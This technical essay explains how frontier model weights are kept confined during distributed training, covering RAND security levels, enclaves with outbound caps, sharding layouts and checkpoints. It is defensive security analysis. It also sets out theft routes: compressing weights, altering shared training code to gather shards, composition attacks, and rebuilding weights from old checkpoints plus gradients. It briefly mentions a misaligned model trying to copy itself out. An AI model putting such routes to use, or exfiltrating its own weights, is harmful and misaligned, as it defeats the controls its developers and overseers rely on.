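# Keeping frontier model weights confined during distributed training and checkpointing

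## Where weights exist during a training run, and who might take them

A large language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the model's calculations, and weights, a very long list of numbers used in those calculations. Engineers write the architecture, but a training run produces the weights by starting them at random values and adjusting them step by step until the model predicts text well. The largest models now have trillions of weights, and most of what a developer spends on chips, data and research goes into producing them.

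Whoever copies the weights gets the result without paying for the run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Besides the weights, a thief needs suitable hardware and the architecture, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy or monitor its use. As of 2024, RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

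A finished model can be stored in a few files on a few guarded machines, but a model in training has to be spread across many more. Thousands of chips read and update its weights at every step, and the developer keeps saving further copies so that a broken machine doesn't destroy weeks of work. The developer has to let all these machines use the weights while keeping them unreadable to anyone who breaks in or already works there.

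Weight theft is a problem of confidentiality, which is only part of AI security. An attacker might also poison the training data or sabotage the run. RAND set such attacks aside to concentrate on theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, also aims to protect the integrity and availability of models. It counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and notes that defences against that insider largely overlap with defences against states. Someone can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way.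 The requests went through ordinary public interfaces and resellers, and no weights had to leave a data centre, so locking up the weights more tightly would not have helped.

### One training step

Accelerators, chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, do the arithmetic of training, and each has its own fast memory. Several sit in a host, an ordinary server with a processor and an operating system, which feeds them data and starts their programs. A large run uses thousands of accelerators at once.

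A step begins when the hosts load a batch of text and pass it to the accelerators. In the forward pass, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each position in the text. The loss measures the model's error as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A correct token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one given 1% adds 4.6.

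The backward pass then computes the gradient, which has one number for every weight. Each number gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Different groups of accelerators usually process different parts of the batch, so they average their gradients over the network before updating any weights, which keeps their copies of the model the same.

Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Most large runs use something from the Adam family, and Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, describes a variant, AdamW, as still the reference choice. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

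$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then changes each weight $\theta$ by the amount

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\hat m_t \,/\, (\epsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_t})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the general size of a step. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both below 1, determine how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, a weight whose gradients are always ten times larger than its neighbour's does not move ten times as far. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

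The run can discard the gradient after each update, but it must keep $m$ and $v$, which make up the optimizer state, because the next step builds on them. The weights, optimizer state and a few progress counters together form the training state. A full checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, from which the run can resume after a crash. If the run resumes from the weights alone, without the averages $m$ and $v$, the first updates can be noisy or spike, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for smaller checkpoints. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which describes a system for faster checkpoints, treats the optimizer state as necessary for a restart.

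A checkpoint is considerably larger than the weights alone because it also contains the optimizer state, $m$ and $v$, which a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need.

### A trillion weights in round numbers

A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) has 2 TB of working weights, because accelerators do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Using 16-bit numbers is faster and saves memory, but small updates would be lost to rounding. The run therefore also keeps a master copy of the weights at four bytes each, and stores both of Adam's averages at four bytes too. The master copy and the two averages take 4 TB each, for a total of 12 TB of training state.

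These round figures are illustrative and describe no particular company's model. Other ways of counting give somewhat different totals. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checkpointing, counts the same 12 bytes per weight but adds the 16-bit working copy, which brings a full snapshot of this model to 14 TB. The 12 TB figure leaves that copy out because rounding the master copy reproduces it. Ranganath's tally of what sits in memory during training also includes the gradients, for up to 16 bytes per weight. The choice of optimizer matters more. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) estimates that a small model that needs 40 GB under Adam needs 27 GB under Muon. The same ratio would cut 12 TB to about 8 TB.

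No single accelerator can hold all this. Han and colleagues tested their system on chips with about 80 GB of memory. It would take some 25 of these chips to hold the 2 TB of working weights and about 150 to hold the full 12 TB, with no room left for the calculation itself. Each chip therefore holds a shard, a part of the weights or of the training state, and there are several ways to divide a model into shards. An attacker who compromises one chip gets only a fragment. This offers some protection, but less than it might seem, because the same software and administrators usually manage all the chips.

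### Where readable copies occur

Encryption can protect weights on a disk or a cable as long as the keys stay out of reach. It does not by itself protect them during computation, because the chip needs the decrypted values to do the arithmetic. During a training run, there are seven places to worry about, where the weights are readable or an attacker could decrypt them with a key kept nearby.

- Accelerator memory, because every step of training uses the weights there.
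- The links between accelerators, because the chips hold different shards and, in some layouts, have to gather a layer's weights from one another just before using them.
- Host memory, because checkpoints often pass through it on their way to storage, and because a spare copy there lets the run restart quickly after a software crash. Some systems put another copy in a neighbouring host in case the first machine dies.
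- Checkpoint storage, a separate file system or storage service, because a power failure can wipe the memory of a whole rack of machines at once.
- Rollout workers, in reinforcement learning, where a model improves through graded practice attempts. These machines run the model to produce the attempts, so they need fresh weights each time the trainers update them.
- Other sites, because one location may lack the power or the chips for the whole job.
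- Leftovers such as crash dumps, caches and forgotten temporary files, which exist because software writes memory out when something goes wrong, or because someone meant to delete a file and didn't.

The first six exist because somebody wanted them, so somebody can list them. Leftover copies are harder to list. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its routes of attack and gives training checkpoints left behind after a run as an instance. The incidents it cites come from outside AI. Someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million people. Attackers also targeted backups of user data that Uber kept in a non-production environment with weaker security. RAND concludes that routes like this work independently of one another, so even an excellent defence of the main copy does not protect a forgotten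 one.

The seven places are also hard to reconcile with RAND's own advice. From the second of its five levels, RAND advises developers to bring all copies of the weights together on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, since most other controls depend on that. Training and much of the work around it tend to put weights on more systems. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings as activities that need direct access to weights. Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in a single run.

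### Who might take them

The protection each place needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category each should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, uses the same scale and calls the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5.

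| Attack category | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely stop these |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: can likely stop these |
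| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely stop most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND's assurances weaken at the higher security levels. It expects an SL3 system to "likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them. The attacker categories describe operations, and the same state can mount more than one kind. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer who plans for SL4 is in effect assuming that no such state will use one of its few OC5 operations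 to steal the developer's weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this assumption will stay safe for a company close to automating AI research, because rival states would have strong reasons to want its model.

SL4 and SL5 are the levels at issue for frontier training runs. Up to SL3, a developer can get a long way by applying good general security practice unusually thoroughly. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and calls for the key protections to be built into hardware. It also asks for four independent security layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, up from two at SL3. During a training run, the developer therefore has to assume that an attacker may control a host's operating system, which normally keeps other programs away from the weights.

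Current practice seems to be some way below that. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level, but the general picture isn't surprising. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone, and the task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it achievable for the leading labs by 2028 or 2029.

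Security specialists disagree about what the upper levels require. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. This dispute is sharper during training, because the engineers who keep a run going tend to need broad access to its machines, often at short notice.

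The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. A new training technique can leak in a conversation, but a thief who has got past every other control still has to send terabytes of weights over a network or carry them out on a drive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" for this reason. The strictest proposals build on this with a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines with an outbound cap, which is a hardware limit on how much data can leave in a given time.

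## What an enclave with a narrow exit would allow

If a data centre caps outbound traffic at 10 GB, nobody can steal more than 10 GB from it over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, makes this point. Most security controls have to anticipate the attack they are meant to stop, but a cap works the same way whether the attacker bribed an engineer or found an unknown flaw in an operating system. The defender does need to know how many bytes a usable copy of the weights takes up and how many bytes legitimate work has to send out, and neither is easy to determine.

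### Requirements from SL3 to SL5

At SL3, RAND wants weights kept in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and production may each have a copy. Any further full copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

Most staff who work with copies of the weights should never be able to read them directly. A developer can restrict staff to reviewed services, such as one that accepts text and returns text. It can let a few of them work freely on computers with no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. It can also let researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, and limit how much the server sends back. RAND suggests keeping such a server's total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. In its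 example, one connection only takes in code and data, and another returns results at up to 400 KB an hour. Much existing software for debugging models or studying their inner workings fits none of these arrangements, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 167 years to take a 2 TB model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB a year, or 30% of the model, far above the 1% limit. The quota therefore protects well against individuals but much less well against someone who has broken into the system that manages the accounts.

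SL4 extends the limit to every network connection. The weights have to stay in a protected setup, physically separate from the outside world. RAND lets the developer make this setup as small as a single device or as large as a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, even traffic to the developer's own offices counts as leaving. Together, all continuous connections may send out only a set share of the weights' size each year. RAND gives 5% as an example and says the right threshold needs more research. Hardware has to enforce the limit, for instance through low-bandwidth cables, so that even an attacker who controls every computer inside can't exceed it. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't offer such a setup.

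At SL5, RAND expects training, and any research that needs direct access to weights, to move to a completely isolated network. Several people must review anything that leaves, including discs and paper, and removals should be rare. Each storage device used to carry data out should hold at most a hundredth of the size of the weights, or 20 GB for a 2 TB model, and the total may not exceed 50 GB a month. The finished model can leave only inside a tamper-resistant device that runs the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

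### The numbers for a 2 TB model

Take the trillion-weight model from the previous section, with 2 TB of working weights. Five per cent of that is 100 GB a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the average rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{3.15 \times 10^{7} \text{ s}} \approx 25{,}000 \text{ bits per second,}$$

or 25 kbit/s. That is roughly one page of plain text every second. At this rate a full copy would take 20 years to get out, by which time nobody would want it.

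A thief doesn't need a full copy. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts a 2 TB model to 500 GB. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. RAND thinks that a portion of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to give dangerous capabilities, which would reduce the 500 GB to 125 GB. RAND therefore advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably less.

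If compression shrinks the model tenfold, it counts as 200 GB, 5% of it is 10 GB a year, and the cap falls to about 2.5 kbit/s. A developer who ignored compression and left the cap at 25 kbit/s would allow 200 GB, the whole compressed model, to leave in two years. A factor of ten may also be too low, since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shrink the number of bytes a defender must protect well below what ordinary use of a model suggests.

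The SL5 figure looks odd next to these, because 50 GB a month is 600 GB a year, which is 30% of the nominal size and six times what SL4 permits.

| Example limit | What it covers | Yearly output, 2 TB model | Average rate | Yearly output if the model counts as 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1% a year | Servers on which researchers run their own code | 20 GB | 5 kbit/s | 2 GB |
| SL4: 5% a year | All continuous connections | 100 GB | 25 kbit/s | 10 GB |
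| SL5: 50 GB a month | Everything that leaves, by cable or by hand | 600 GB | 150 kbit/s | 600 GB (the figure is fixed) |

SL5 is still the stricter level because it includes every control from the levels below. The 5% limit still applies to continuous connections. Of the 600 GB, at most 100 GB could go out over a cable, and the rest would have to leave on discs or drives that several people had examined and approved.

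The fixed monthly allowance is still generous, though. If the model's effective size is 200 GB, the allowance adds up to a whole copy in four months. Protecting the weights would then depend more on the reviewers than on the limit, and the reviewers would have to distinguish harmless files from files with weights hidden in them. The same allowance would be much less worrying for a model ten times larger.

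RAND allows a developer several protected setups, each holding its own copy of the weights, and its wording suggests that each has its own limit on outgoing data. An attacker inside four of them could take a different quarter of the model from each and finish four times as fast. The safer reading is that all setups with the same model share one limit.

### The Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 standard

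The SL5 Task Force has tried to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into something a developer could build. On the default path, AI will probably be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that runs the effort. Version 0.1 of the task force's draft standard, from March 2026, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

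Thiergart and colleagues propose two nested boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where the developer does its sensitive work. This network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but it may connect several buildings, including offices. Inside it are one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that reads their weights directly. Each enclave must fit within a single facility.

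The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped, which normally means having no network connection. But new code has to get in and results have to get out, so each enclave has a controlled link to the rest of the SL5 Network, and the outbound cap applies to that link. A thief using the network would first have to get the weights through the cap and then across the outer gap.

Only approved software runs inside an enclave. The developer has to test and cryptographically sign each program first, including the code on the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside, so an engineer can't open a session on a training machine to try things out. Rapid experimentation happens in the surrounding network. For example, if a protected model writes and launches its own research experiments, they run there, on confined machines without access to the model's weights.

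The cap has to be physical. Thiergart and colleagues also want the developer to monitor traffic, track bandwidth use and look for data hidden in innocent-looking output, but they treat the cap as the limit that still holds if an attacker evades all of that. Their draft doesn't set the bandwidth threshold, which would depend on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects. It also doesn't settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

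### Putting the whole cluster inside

Training moves far too much data for a cap like this to be placed near the accelerators. A full checkpoint of the example model is 12 TB, which would take 120 years to send through a 25 kbit/s exit, and a run saves checkpoints many times a day. Sending the 2 TB of working weights once to a group of rollout workers would take 20 years.

A boundary around a single device, which RAND allows at SL4, doesn't help either, because no single accelerator can hold the model and the chips have to exchange data at every step. RAND lists syncing weights between chips during training among the unsolved problems of its tamper-resistant device.

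The solution is to put the entire cluster inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues place any system that needs large volumes of data there, so that its traffic doesn't count toward the cap. For a training run, that means the accelerators, their hosts, the network between them, the checkpoint storage and the rollout workers. Only small outputs, such as measurements of the run's progress, leave the enclave. The cap applies only to outgoing data, which suits training because datasets of many terabytes have to come in, while the results that people read are far smaller.

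In an enclave this large, the cap on outbound traffic also covers leftover copies of the weights, such as crash dumps and forgotten temporary files. The developer doesn't have to find every copy for the cap to work, but it still has to stop people from carrying out drives.

The drawback is that thousands of machines are now on the trusted side, each with an operating system, drivers, network cards and a lot of third-party software. This is in tension with RAND's own requirements. From SL3, RAND wants code that handles weights to have a small attack surface and use as little external code as possible. By SL4, it wants every application reviewed before it may run, and acknowledges that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail because they depend on so many other packages. Securing one of them, or building a replacement, would take a very significant effort. RAND also wants the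 source code of all hardware audited, and singles out network cards and GPUs, the two components a training cluster has most of, as a particularly large gap.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, made the general point that more complexity means more attack surface. Thiergart listed a radically simpler set of training software among the open problems and wanted it within one to two years. The published draft sets out approval and signing rules for such software, but most of the simplification still has to be done.

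Debugging would also be harder, because engineers would have to diagnose a stalled run with tools approved in advance, on machines where they can't type commands freely. RAND says that a developer at SL5 shouldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem. In a run on thousands of accelerators, a fault that takes an extra day to find wastes a day of compute on all of them.

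With all this inside the enclave, someone may well break in eventually. The cap is useful because it would still limit how much data they could take. It would not stop them from sabotaging the run, and it would do little to protect small secrets such as a training technique, since about 270 MB can leave in a day at 25 kbit/s.

### Whether useful work fits through the exit

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires the protected models to be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the developer needs other controls. RAND similarly warned that limiting output may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. If the same enclave also held a 20 GB model trained to imitate the large one, a cap of 25 kbit/s would let the entire small model out in about 74 days. The developer would have to base the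 cap on the smallest model it wants to protect, or keep that model somewhere else.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and needn't restrict legitimate use much. Others thought they were ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming legitimate use. RAND doesn't report either side's reasoning, but some of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what is inside the boundary.

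A cluster that only trains has little to send out. If engineers record a thousand four-byte measurements at every ten-second step, the cluster produces 3.2 kbit/s, which fits easily under 25 kbit/s but not under the 2.5 kbit/s that follows from RAND's tenfold discount. To meet the lower limit, the engineers would have to record less or summarize the measurements inside the enclave, which seems tolerable. Samples of the model's writing and research into its inner workings would need more bandwidth, so staff would have to analyse most of that material inside.

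Serving the public is much harder. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text model receives ten pages a day, or about 30 KB. A 25 kbit/s exit could then serve about 9,000 people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending only high-level plans for weaker models outside to carry out. Their SL5 Network has no public users, and they expect the most valuable use of such models to be research inside the company.

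Anthropic has some practical experience with milder limits. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls on outbound bandwidth among its protections against non-state thieves. The company's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, explains that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough that removing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems. It also found that imposing limits forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems. This is decent evidence that a working AI company can operate under some limit, but we can infer little from it about a cap of a few kilobits per second, which is supposed to protect the weights without any detection.

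Compression can also help the defender, because text compresses more easily than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues fitted an open model with small add-ons for particular subjects, such as code or fiction, and used it to compress chat conversations losslessly to about 9% of their size as a plain list of token numbers. Still assuming ten pages a day, that would raise the 9,000 users to over 200,000, which is still few for a popular service.

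They also tried a far narrower channel, in which a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and a large one inside replies to ten yes-or-no questions about it, so ten bits cross the boundary. Of the problems that the large model could solve and the small one couldn't, the small model then got 23% to 72% right on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

Those percentages make the method look better than it is. The small model did nearly as well on many tests when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, it recovered 6.5% of the problems this way and 7.9% with the large model's help. The large model also had the correct solution while answering, which it wouldn't have in real use. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test open-ended work such as writing or advice, where there is no single right answer to steer towards.

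## How a run divides a model among thousands of accelerators

Even inside an enclave, the 12 TB of training state in the trillion-weight example has to be spread over many chips, whose memory must also hold gradients and activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to the chip maker's training software, gives figures for a model with 405 billion weights. The weights take 810 GB, Adam's averages and the master copy 4,860 GB, and the gradients 1,620 GB. The activations, which a checkpoint doesn't contain, take the most memory, at about 5,575 GB.

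A single chip would also be too slow. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 519 billion weights, which the company planned around 1,024 NVIDIA H200 chips running for about 75 days, or about 210 years of work for one H200.

### What each accelerator holds and exchanges

Data parallelism gives every accelerator a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Once per step, the accelerators add up their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes numbers and receives the total. In large runs, each copy of the model is split into shards across a group of accelerators, and each accelerator adds up gradients with the accelerators in other groups that hold the same shard.

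Tensor parallelism is one of several ways to divide the model within a group. It slices each weight matrix, so an accelerator holds a strip of every matrix in its layers. Each accelerator can compute only part of each result and has to combine activations with its neighbours in every layer. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this traffic is hard to overlap with computation and is fast only over the short links between neighbouring accelerators. That limits how many slices are practical.

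Pipeline parallelism divides the model between layers. One accelerator holds the first few layers and passes its activations to the accelerator that holds the next few. In the backward pass, the second accelerator sends back the gradients of those activations. This needs little communication, but accelerators sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

Expert parallelism divides a mixture-of-experts model by placing its experts, which are small networks within a layer, on different accelerators. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion weights, has 256 experts in each of 58 layers, and a router picks eight of them per layer for each token. Each accelerator sends its tokens' activations to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back. For DeepSeek-V3, this takes 116 exchanges in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass.

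None of this removes the waste in data parallelism, where every group would store the same optimizer state and compute the same update. A sharded optimizer splits that work. If $d$ accelerators hold the same shard of the weights, each keeps the master copy and Adam's averages for only $1/d$ of it, updates that part, and sends the new weights to the others. NVIDIA puts the memory needed on each accelerator at

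$$6 + \frac{12}{d} \text{ bytes per weight in its shard.}$$

The 6 bytes are the 16-bit working weight and a 32-bit gradient, and the 12 bytes are the master copy and the two averages.

Full sharding also splits the working weights among the $d$ accelerators. Each one stores a small slice, gathers the rest of a matrix just before using it, and discards the gathered part afterwards. It must do this in both the forward and backward passes of every microbatch, the portion of a batch that the accelerators process at once.

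For a defender, the important difference between these methods is whether they send weights over the network. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism send activations and leave the weights in place. A sharded optimizer sends weights once per step, and full sharding sends them several times per step, in readable form unless the links are encrypted.

### How many complete copies a cluster holds

Suppose the trillion-weight model trains on 16,384 accelerators in groups of 256. A group might consist of 16 pipeline stages, with 16 accelerators sharing the experts and matrices of each stage. Each accelerator then holds 2 TB / 256, or about 7.8 GB, of working weights. The 64 groups hold 64 complete copies of the weights, 128 TB in all.

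Without a sharded optimizer, each accelerator would also hold 47 GB of master weights and averages. Splitting these across the 64 groups cuts that to 0.73 GB. The cluster then holds one copy of the full training state, in 16,384 pieces. Because that state includes the master weights, it contains a 65th copy of the model, at higher precision than the other 64. After every update, each accelerator receives new values for nearly all of its 7.8 GB of weights from its counterparts, which sends about 126 TB of weights over the network per step across the cluster.

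Other layouts store fewer copies, but the accelerators still have to assemble the weights in order to use them.

| Layout on 16,384 accelerators | Complete working copies stored | Stored on each accelerator | Assembled on each accelerator during a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 256, sharded optimizer only | 64 | 7.8 GB | 7.8 GB (already there) |
| Groups of 256, full sharding across every 4 groups | 16 | 2.0 GB | 7.8 GB |
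| Groups of 256, full sharding across all 64 groups | 1 | 0.12 GB | 7.8 GB |
| No groups, full sharding across the whole cluster | 1 | 0.12 GB | 2 TB, a few matrices at a time |

The last layout has the fewest stored copies and is probably the worst for secrecy. Every accelerator receives the entire model, piece by piece, in each pass, so an attacker who controlled one accelerator could in principle collect all of it. The layout would also be very slow, because gathering 2 TB takes 40 seconds at the 50 GB/s that NVIDIA quotes for a link between servers, and each accelerator would have to do this twice per microbatch.

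Practical layouts fall somewhere in between. Fan and colleagues let a small set of accelerators share each slice of the weights, so that the constant gathering stays on the fastest links. Other sets hold identical replicas, and the sets exchange gradients once per step over slower links. Fan and colleagues used their software to run a model with 2 trillion weights on 12,288 accelerators.

The choice of optimizer can reintroduce copies. Adam updates each weight separately, so a sharded optimizer can split a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a successor to DeepSeek-V3, describes assigning each accelerator at most five complete matrices. For matrices outside the experts, DeepSeek also limits how many accelerators share this work. Additional groups of accelerators repeat the same calculation and keep their own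 copies of the optimizer state.

### Layouts of documented runs

SK Telecom used 16 pipeline stages, split each stage's experts over eight accelerators, and used no tensor parallelism, so a complete copy of the model took up 128 accelerators. The run had eight copies on its first 1,024 chips and twelve after the company expanded it to 1,536. At two bytes per weight, each chip held a little over 8 GB of weights, much as in the worked example. Because expert parallelism divides only the experts, the smaller parts of the model, such as its attention layers, existed in many more copies.

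*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips with a different layout. The run used several replicas of the model, each fully sharded, with the experts split among the accelerators of a single server. Weights therefore moved between accelerators throughout every step.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes training Laguna M.1, which has 226 billion weights, on 6,144 H200 chips, with the experts split over eight chips joined by fast links. The replicas apply the same updates, so their weights should be identical to the last bit. Poolside's software regularly compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the replicas' weights to catch faulty chips that compute wrong results without reporting an error. A layout that stores only one copy would not allow this check, which is a reason not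 to treat every extra copy as a mistake.

Apart from checkpoints, the only data Poolside describes passing through host memory is the training text. One process on the host fetches batches from a data service, and the training process copies them to the accelerators, a path that no weights need to take.

NVIDIA's software has an option that moves the master weights and Adam's averages into host memory after each update and fetches them back before the next. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA reports that this frees 15 to 20 GB on each accelerator and adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step. With the option on, the most precise copy of the weights spends most of the step in memory that the host's operating system can normally read, and at SL4 and above an attacker may control that system. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to encrypt data before the host can reach it, which would allow the option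 to stay on safely. But a very large run has little need for it. In the worked example it would free only 0.73 GB per accelerator, so switching it off as a precaution gives up little memory.

### Whether sharding keeps the weights secret

In the worked example, each accelerator holds 0.4% of the model, perhaps a sixteenth of the experts from a sixteenth of the layers. That fraction is useless to someone who steals only one chip.

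Sharding helps less against an attacker who can reach a few dozen machines. With eight accelerators to a host, a complete copy of the model occupies 32 of the cluster's 2,048 hosts. The cluster holds 64 copies, so each part of the model is on 64 hosts. An attacker who broke into hosts at random would have every part after about 125 hosts, or 6% of the cluster. They could stop sooner if RAND is right that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to be dangerous.

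An attacker has little reason to break into hosts one at a time, because the developer manages them as one system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists several threats that aren't confined to one machine. Administrators may abuse their access. Servers contain a small management processor that works below the operating system and is controlled over a central management network. Software can also arrive already compromised, as in December 2022, when attackers used a malicious package named torchtriton to target PyTorch, a framework on which much training software depends. Each accelerator in a run executes largely the same code, so a bad package would reach all the shards together. Training teams also sometimes need very recent software. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* mentions searching through nightly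 versions of a package for one that worked with the set-up.

Credentials are concentrated too. At Poolside, researchers start any job, up to around 10,000 accelerators, through a single control system, which AI agents also use to run experiments and debug training. This is a sensible way to do research quickly, but sharding the weights wouldn't hinder an attacker with the right account.

Training software includes operations that reassemble scattered pieces, because ordinary training requires them. Full sharding gathers weights constantly. Poolside's version of Muon collects the complete gradient of a matrix on one accelerator. When a Poolside run restarts, one replica reads the checkpoint and broadcasts the weights to the rest. These operations normally work only if every member of the group takes part, so an attacker can't obtain the model by calling one from a single accelerator, but can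 do so by changing the program that all the members run.

This makes it hard to guard a gather with the usual controls. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorize critical operations on protected weights, but no one can approve each gather when gathers happen many times a second. People have to approve the program instead, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues insist on signed code. Signed code still allows what they call composition attacks, in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are each permitted, and they note that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy they consider promising is to allow only fixed bundles of operations that someone has verified not to leak data, singly or in combination, though this may make the software harder to write.

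A developer could also make sharding protect the weights better by giving different parts of each group separate administrators and credentials, so that no single account could reach a complete copy. This would slow repairs, since a fault often involves machines in more than one part.

### Why gradients and optimizer state need protection too

Gradients cross the network at every step and look less valuable than weights, since nobody can run a model from gradients alone. With an old copy of the weights, though, they become valuable. If $\theta_0$ is the old copy and $\Delta\theta_t$ the change at step $t$, the current weights are

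$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\theta_t$$

The sum of the weight changes over a series of training steps has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model however many steps it covers. Anyone who has an outdated copy of the model, say from a poorly guarded backup, can add the sum of the changes since then to get the new model.

Gradients alone are not enough to compute the weight changes, because Adam's update also depends on the running averages $m$ and $v$. The thief needs the averages from the time of the old copy and the summed gradients of every later step. An old full checkpoint contains the averages along with the weights. With those and the gradients, the thief can apply the same update rule as the run. Poolside's replicas each apply the update this way, and its hash checks show that they stay identical. Poolside first had to fix several sources of randomness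 in its arithmetic. With slightly different software, the thief's copy would drift a little, but probably not enough to spoil the model.

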